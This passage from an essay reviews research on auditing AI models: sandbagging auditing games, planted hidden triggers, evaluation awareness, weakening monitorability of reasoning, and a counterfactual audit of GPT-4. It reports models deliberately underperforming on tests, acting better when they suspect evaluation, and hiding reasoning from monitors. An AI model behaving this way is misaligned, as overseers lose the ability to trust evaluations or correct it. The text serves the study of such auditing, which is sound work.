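In both experiments the auditors knew that somebody had planted a fault. An examiner of a real model does not know whether it has one, and has to avoid both accusing a harmless model and clearing a bad one. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for this by including harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game about models that deliberately do badly on tests, which could hide a dangerous ability. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed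 on purpose. The other three had distracting habits, such as using double negatives. A second team had to decide which models were underperforming on purpose, without knowing how the first team had trained them.

In the first round, the examiners had 160 person-hours and could study the models' answers, try different prompts, and use probes on the internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two bad ones and judging all three harmless ones to be bad. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. This time they classified two of the five correctly, still fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would get right on average.

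The extra training was more useful than that score suggests. After training on a single correct example of a test question, the underperforming models showed their full ability. But some harmless models improved too, so a better score did not prove that a model was one of the underperformers. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove underperformance, which is easier than detecting it. An examiner who wants to use the training needs either the model's weights or a developer willing to run it for them.

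The game was hard on the examiners because their opponents were trying to fool them. Only one team of examiners took part, and Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate error rates reliably from ten models, five of which came from an easier practice game. Still, this experiment is the closest of these to a real examination, and the examiners lost even though they had access to the models' internals.

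Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones for another reason. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model on one narrow subject leaves strong traces of that subject in its activations that simple tools can detect. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults arose gradually during ordinary training.

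Shone and Dunlap's method, published in November 2026, uses such changes. When a developer trains a model further, the neurons stay in the same places, so an auditor with both versions can compare them neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap used this comparison to look for the neurons behind trained-in behaviours in models with hidden triggers, models that had become broadly harmful after training on one narrow task, and models that had picked up a trait through subliminal learning, which a reader of the training data might miss. They also found that training usually reuses neurons that already had a function, so the auditor can draw on what she knows about the earlier version.

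Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out a cyberattack, and then check that it can no longer answer questions on the subject. In the same study, most of the removal methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a low test score may not mean that the knowledge is gone.

An auditor who finds a planted behaviour has proved that it is there, but how much she learns from finding nothing depends on how often she would miss one. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If she uses the best tool in *AuditBench*, which finds 58 percent of faults, finding nothing lowers the chance of a fault from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, where the average success rate was 22.2 percent, finding nothing would lower it only to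 about 8 percent. Better tools will improve these figures, but theoretical work has shown that some planted behaviours can escape inspection even when the examiner has the full weights.

### Models that suspect a test

Audits of behaviour have a further weakness, which has grown since 2023. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call "evaluation awareness", and behave better than it otherwise would. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

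A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure. If it behaves the same way elsewhere, an examiner can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than 0.3 percent of similar situations. But suppose that in 96 percent of the tests the model considers that it might be in a test, and that it always behaves well when it does. Then only the other 40 tests show how it behaves when it doesn't consider this, and the examiner can only conclude that its failure rate in such cases is below about 7 percent. Running more tests of the same kind would help slowly, because only one in 25 would provide evidence about that rate.

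A model can consider that it might be in a test and still act exactly as it otherwise would, and Anthropic encourages its models to do so. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the company has not shown how far Mythos 5.2 does this. Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools review its audit conversations. In 43 percent of them, the investigator found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema could not tell from Anthropic's report whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

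The 43 percent figure depends on reading the network's internal activity, because a model may suspect a test without saying so in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody can check directly what the model believed, so they checked whether their measurements changed as expected. Signs of suspicion were more common in test conversations than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This is decent evidence that the tool detects something real, though it does not show how often the tool misses it.

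A model's written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to concentrate on the long-term goal of fully understanding how networks work. It now spends more of its time detecting misbehaviour that models do not put into words. In May 2026, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) warned that the foundations of current audits were likely to erode. By December, some of the properties that the institute tracks had weakened faster than it expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026).

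All this makes access to weights more valuable than it was in 2023. Behaviour was probably a better guide then, because GPT-4 was much less capable and so, by Bowman's argument, less likely to recognise that it was being tested.

### The same audit on GPT-4

In March 2023, GPT-4's outside examiners had the same kind of access as the team that lost. They could chat with the model, but OpenAI's API accepted only messages in the chat format, so they could not have the model continue raw text or generate the user's turn. They also could not train it further.

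If OpenAI had published the training data and its instructions to raters, outsiders could have begun the kind of search that worked in 2025. Searching trillions of words would have taken money and engineering, but no new science. They would have been less likely to find an answer than the winning teams in 2025, who could read about the flaws in documents Anthropic had written. Nobody is known to have deliberately trained an aim into GPT-4, and if it picked up a bad one by accident, there might not have been any document describing it.

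With the weights, outsiders could have put any text through the model, including the kinds that did best in *AuditBench*. Having a model write the user's turn was not yet in the literature, but it doesn't require later technology. They could also have trained probes, and trained GPT-4 on correct answers to see whether it had been performing below its ability. Few would have had the hardware. If the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion weights is right, the file would take up 3.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, enough to fill 45 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Comparing neurons before and after post-training would also have required the base model, doubling the storage. The comparison would have been messier than in Shone and Dunlap's experiments, because post-training changed GPT-4's behaviour in many ways at once.

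The other tools came too late to be used in March 2023. The papers that Sheshadri and colleagues cite for sparse autoencoders date from the autumn of 2023, and OpenAI published its work using one on GPT-4 in June 2024. Tools that describe a network's activity in sentences and AI agents that can carry out an audit by themselves came later still. An outsider with every file in March 2023 could have tried the "logit lens", a technique from 2020 that reads off a model's unfinished predictions partway through the calculation, but in *AuditBench* it provided little benefit on any type of model.

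Outsiders also would have had no way to score their own work on GPT-4. Anthropic could tell which teams had won because it had planted the aim they were looking for. If a team had spent three days with all of GPT-4's files and found nothing, nobody, including OpenAI, could have told it whether it had missed something.
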